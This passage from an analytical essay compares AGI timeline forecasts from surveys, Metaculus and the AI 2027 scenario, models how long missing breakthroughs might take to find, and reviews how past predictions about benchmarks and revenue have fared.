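| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| The same | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| The same | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026, experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 |
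| The same, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is illogical, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. One possible cause is that before answering about all occupations, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They may have found it harder to imagine machines replacing a surgeon than doing "every task". Another possible cause is that people were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks.

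A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Quoting 2047 without 2116 is itself a choice, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that turning survey answers into a single curve requires further judgment calls.

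The panel's 2050 is easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Multiplying the two gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is several years later. The experts also didn't simply extend recent trends. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had already found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

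In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). The question did not specify a date, and "current approaches" is vague. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030 from a new method introduced in 2027.

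Some researchers seem to think that AGI needs a breakthrough but isn't far away. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, for a total of 66% by 2031. But 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the sample must belong to both. The sample is small, and the people who answer such a survey may not be typical.

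### How often breakthroughs arrive

To turn a missing idea into a date, a forecaster has to say how long such ideas take to find. The simplest model assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random, with an average wait of T years. The chance of at least one within t years is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If T is 5, the chance of a breakthrough within five years is 63%.

T is hard to estimate because there are so few breakthroughs to count. One could count three since the start of 2012: the success of deep neural networks at recognizing images that year, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. Three in 15 years is an average of one every five years, but a 90% confidence interval for the average wait runs from about 2 to 18 years. The table shows how long it would take to have an even chance of finding everything that is missing.

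| Average wait | If one idea is missing | If two are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 18 years | 12 years | 30 years |

So two people who agree that two ideas are missing, and who accept the same list of past breakthroughs, can reasonably disagree by more than 25 years about when those ideas will be discovered. Their estimates also leave out the time needed to build a large system that uses the ideas.

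Which breakthroughs belong on the list is debatable. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* counts new drivers of progress and finds one every couple of years. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Language models became the next big thing, but they are deep learning, so his prediction could be judged right or wrong. Past breakthroughs may also be the wrong kind to count, since nobody knows whether continual learning is as hard as inventing the transformer or much harder. The rate of breakthroughs also changes over time. Far more people work on AI than in 2012, the easier ideas may be gone, and AI that doubled the speed of the search would cut an average wait of five years to two and a half. Even a forecaster who expects people to make the discovery therefore has to estimate how much AI will help them.

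Grace and colleagues tried to avoid counting breakthroughs by asking researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they started working in it, and then extending that pace. The median result was 19 years. The pace already reflects past breakthroughs, but the estimate depends on researchers knowing how much is left, and they may not be able to see what is missing.

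Other forecasters list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This estimate is too low if success at one step makes success at the others more likely, or if some of the steps prove unnecessary.

Whether any new ideas are needed can matter more than how quickly they are found. Hassabis gave even odds that one or two big ideas were still needed. If one and two are equally likely, at 25% each, and the average wait is five years per idea, the chance of having every necessary idea within three years is 64%. With an average wait of 18 years, it is still 54%, because there is a 50% chance that no new idea is needed. For LeCun, who is sure that something is missing, the same change cuts the chance of finding a single idea within three years from 45% to 15%.

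## Comparing the forecasts and checking their record

LeCun expects human-level AI to take at least ten years, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Both could be right, because an AI could take over a company's AI research long before any machine can plan in the physical world as well as a person. Many other disagreements about dates are also smaller than they seem, because the forecasters are predicting different events.

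### The events behind the dates

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* requires one system to pass several on-screen tests, including a typed conversation and an old Atari game. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is much more demanding. According to the copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, the system must reliably get through a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which the judges try to expose it as an AI. It must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model car.

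In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger one. Forecasters put half of their probability between September 2026 and November 2029 for the weaker question, and between March 2028 and October 2036 for the stronger one. The stronger question's robot requirement can't account for the whole three-year gap between the medians, because its conversation test is also harder.

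In another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a median of 28 months between the weaker system and the first superintelligent AI. Added to September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the system that can build a model car. This date is approximate because medians don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, either forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive while robots are still clumsy, or they haven't checked their answers to the different questions against each other.

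Some predictions need interpretation before anyone can compare them. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that can advance AI research without human help, at roughly human speed or faster, and can do virtually all the remote research work in most scientific fields.

The table starts with coding and ends with physical work.

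| Milestone | Includes physical work? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | No | November 2027 (Kokotajlo) or January 2030 (Lifland), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Automated AI researcher under human supervision | No | March 2028, OpenAI's target |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | 2027, Lifland and colleagues; less than 50% for 2027, Mowshowitz |
| AI research without human involvement | No | 60% by the end of 2028, Jack Clark |
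| "Powerful AI" | No | Early 2027, Anthropic |
| Weaker Metaculus question | No | September 2027 |
| AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | 35% to 65% before 2028, Lifland and colleagues |
| Full automation of remote work | No | About 2045, Erdil |
| AI that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | No | 2050 if it happens this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts |
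| Stronger Metaculus question | Yes | November 2030 |
| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Apparently | 2042, AI Impacts' survey |

Forecasts can differ even when they define the event in nearly the same way. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people about the event in the last row, in almost the same words. Half of them expected it by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, while AI Impacts' median, in a survey at about the same time, was 2042. The 12-year gap probably comes largely from who answered. AI Digest had mostly recruited its own readers and followers, and three-quarters of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. AI Impacts had written to people who publish at the main AI conferences.

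### Two probabilities behind one date

Even forecasters who mean the same event can disagree about two separate things: when AI research will be automated, and how likely AGI is soon afterward. Consider two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben. Both think there is a 50% chance that AI research will be automated by 2028, and both give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 if it isn't. If it is, Ana gives AGI by 2030 a 70% chance and Ben gives it 20%. Their overall probabilities are

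Ana: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

Ben: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

Suppose a report persuades both that automation by 2028 is 90% likely. Ana's probability of AGI by 2030 rises to 64%, but Ben's rises only to 19%. Ben has accepted all of the evidence, though Ana may think he is ignoring it. His probability stays low because he doubts that automated researchers would quickly produce AGI, a question the report didn't address.

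Real forecasters also differ in this way. A commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did but expert-level AI later, so which of them seems more cautious depends on the date one compares.

Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* breaks the problem down further, into four questions: how soon AI will start to improve AI directly, how fast the improvement will go, how long it will last, and how far away transformative AI will be when that improvement begins. Ana and Ben agree on the first, so the difference between their forecasts of 70% and 20% must come from the other three.

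The same report gives reasons for the 10% they both assign to AGI without automated research. In one of its seven scenarios, larger models with more computing power are enough to produce transformative AI by 2035. In two others, people find a new approach that works quickly. Someone who finds these scenarios likely could expect AGI by 2035 without believing in the research-automation route.

### Attempts to find the real disagreement

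METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that tried to measure where forecasters disagree. Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

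The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants then had to suppose that AI was already doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The gap almost vanished, mainly because the superforecasters raised their estimates. Surprisingly, even under that assumption, the typical participant thought the acceleration was unlikely.

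The groups differed more about a stronger condition, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. Under that condition, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme changes. With only 18 participants, the exact medians mean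 little. But like Ana and Ben, the two groups agreed more about how fast AI could advance than about what the advance would lead to.

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, divides the dispute similarly in *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades*, which compares "AI 2027" with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He reduces it to two assumptions. One is that autonomous coders can make AI advance much faster, about 25 times faster in "AI 2027". The other is that advanced AI can gain control of enough of the physical world to transform the economy quickly. In "AI 2027", companies in special zones with little regulation convert car factories and reach a million new robots a month by mid-2028.

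Weinberg is more skeptical of the physical assumption because he expects a public backlash as AI takes jobs and robots become more visible. A military race with China would have the opposite effect, and he doesn't know which effect would be stronger.

Weinberg's two assumptions leave out the main claim of the direct route, that generative AI might get stuck below human level. A commenter on the essay raises this possibility and says that in that case "no amount of speedup matters". If AGI is defined by cognitive ability, this missing assumption matters more than Weinberg's second one, because a company could have AGI before it had built any robots.

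### How "AI 2027" has done

"AI 2027" made enough specific predictions to check against events. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put real progress at about 65% of the speed in the story. Most of the story's descriptions of how people would use AI were on schedule.

The group had predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, but the group had predicted June. In the story, the leading American company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the group estimated that the real lead was no more than two months.

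The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged them by category so that the seven about computing power would not dominate the list of 15. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The time-horizon grade also depended on correcting an error in the graph the group originally published. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace on a typical curve from the model for a story moving at that speed.

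*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by August 2026 the group had raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. The story's early-2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, had held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter had done worse. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as far as the group could tell, and OpenAI and Anthropic had weaker security than the story's leading company. The biggest numerical miss was on public attention. The survey the group used showed no increase in the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem.

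These are the group's grades for its own work. It published the individual predictions, so other people can redo the sums.

METR's November estimate for Anthropic seemed to answer the objection from Second Thoughts that AI's uplift to research was far behind the story. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. This looks wrong at first, since their figure was 1.7 and the story had an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026. But the 1.9 applies only to software research, while the 1.7 applies to all AI progress. If half of progress comes from better software and the rest is unchanged, an uplift of 1.9 gives

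0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 = 1.45

To reach 1.7 overall, AI would have to make software research about 2.4 times as fast.

Time horizons give nearly the opposite result. At the story's pace, the 80% horizon would reach about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. According to the comparison in Naam's critique, extrapolations from benchmark scores put the newest OpenAI models at roughly nine hours. That is almost four doublings short, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. Naam finds that the story overestimated AI's ability on real research tasks inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the story or the METR trend implied.

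Real progress is months ahead of "AI 2027" on how much AI speeds up research, but more than a year behind it on the length of tasks AI can do reliably (its time horizon). Either AI can greatly speed up research while being unreliable on long tasks, or at least one of the measurements is misleading. The first explanation is plausible, since researchers can discard failed attempts, but it would mean time horizons are a poor guide to when automated research will take off.

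Another forecast for 2027 has a more mixed record. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by that year. A 2026 review, also titled *Situational Awareness*, lists three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

### Good benchmark forecasts, poor revenue forecasts

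The 421 people in the AI Digest survey also made predictions for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI helped to grade.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
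| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts were almost exact, but revenue was nearly twice the forecast. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right starting figure, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

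People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected them later, so skill at predicting scores is little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe. Lifland and Erdil, for instance, disagree less about how quickly scores will rise than about how much the scores mean. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches the human experts who set its standard. AI passed that level in 2025, but people still direct AI research a year later.

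Patel has written that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. The revenue figures don't fit this well, because customers' spending on AI grew faster than even this unusually optimistic group had expected.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Forecast dates have also moved back and forth. The median for the stronger Metaculus question was April 2030 in February 2025. It moved to June 2033 by late October and back to November 2030 by mid-2026. The median for the weaker question moved less, from December 2026 at the end of 2024 to September 2027 in mid-2026.

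In 2025 many people were reacting to models that had improved less than they hoped. After GPT-5 came out in August, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave very early dates a lower probability. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2033 in July to 2035 in November. Then coding agents improved quickly, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. Wiblin recorded a video about why experts' dates had become later, but opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates by the time he published it.

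Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's dates have changed far more. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts his median at roughly 2070 as of 2018, 2050 as of early 2020 and 2030 as of November 2020. The first two are guesses based on the chance he gave human-level AI by 2040, and the third refers to a "point of no return". Even so, his median moved by decades in two years and has stayed within a few years of 2030 since.

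In October 2025, Metaculus's middle range for the stronger question ran from 2028 to 2045, so a three-year shift in the median was small compared with the uncertainty forecasters already admitted. These changes therefore don't show that the forecasts are worthless, but anyone who changed a career or a policy because of the 2033 median would have had to reconsider within a year.

### Skeptical predictions that failed

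Some skeptics changed their minds quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop". Wiblin reports that two months later Karpathy was calling them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession.

In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now thought it probably wouldn't come this decade. That month, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. A year after Marcus's article, Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Marcus could still be right about AGI, but the change of mind he cited lasted only months.

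The claim that language models can't produce original results has the worst record, given the mathematical proofs they produced in 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude has since shortened the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Forecasts that AI would long remain bad at unfamiliar games also proved wrong within months, when scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply.

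The skeptics' failed predictions mostly concern computer tasks with a clear test of success. Skeptics have done better on robots, where Brooks's "no earlier than" dates have held up, and on how long AI takes to spread through ordinary workplaces. This pattern fits the direct route reasonably well, but it also fits the view that automation reaches easily checked tasks first.

Several skeptical predictions are still open. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) says that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders and will not substantially speed up software projects. It rejects the prediction in "AI 2027" that by July 2027 AI will make games of 2025 quality in a month. The prediction about software projects already looks doubtful for AI companies, where agents write most of the code.

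### Observations that could separate the two routes

Faster coding is a poor way to tell the routes apart, because Hassabis and others who think something is missing also expect AI to write nearly all code. These observations are more useful:

| Observation | Threshold | If automated research leads to AGI | If people must find something first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of AI progress | As much effective compute growth in two years as in 2018 through 2023 | Progress passes the threshold and keeps accelerating | The pace levels off |
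| METR's time horizons | Tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024 | Growth stays at least this fast | Growth slows toward the old rate |
| Month-long research projects | 80% success, or better results than human researchers | AI progress speeds up sharply soon afterward | People still have to supply the main ideas |
| Major new methods | At least one a year as important as reasoning models | AI finds an increasing share of them | People find them |
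| Expert-level work outside AI research | No agreed threshold | It follows automated research within months or a few years | It waits for a further human discovery |

The first threshold comes from METR's pilot. Companies could also reach it by buying many more chips, though the participants thought that unlikely and expected the fastest gains to come from post-training. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is well below three and close to what one would expect if AI remained only a good assistant. In the slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines*, written in January 2025, AI makes human researchers twice as fast but never finds the necessary breakthroughs itself, and it has no earth-shaking effect by 2035.

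*METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that the tenfold growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing power, but its median forecast for AGI was still only three years away. A slowdown alone would therefore not show that people must find a missing idea, especially if companies were running out of chips to add at the time.

The month-long threshold comes partly from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought in August 2025 that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once models succeeded at 80% of month-long tasks. At the pace of progress then, he expected models to reach that point in about four years. Anthropic's pace nearly doubled while the extrapolated 80% horizon was still only hours long. If AI caused most of that increase, the threshold was too high for a first acceleration, though it might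 still be right for a much larger one.

*What Indicators* expects that reaching AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, probably including continual learning. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must be able to replace people cost-effectively at more than 95% of economic activity. None of the methods introduced since reasoning models in 2024 is clearly as important, yet progress has been fast. Either smaller improvements can substitute for breakthroughs, or the recent gains are mostly in areas that didn't need a breakthrough.

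It also matters whether people or agents come up with the research ideas. People still supplied nearly all the main ideas for OpenAI's latest models. If agents began to originate most of the ideas that made it into new models, the direct route would lose one of its main arguments. The remaining argument would be that some abilities, such as handling objects or learning over years in a real job, are hard for an automated lab to test on a computer.
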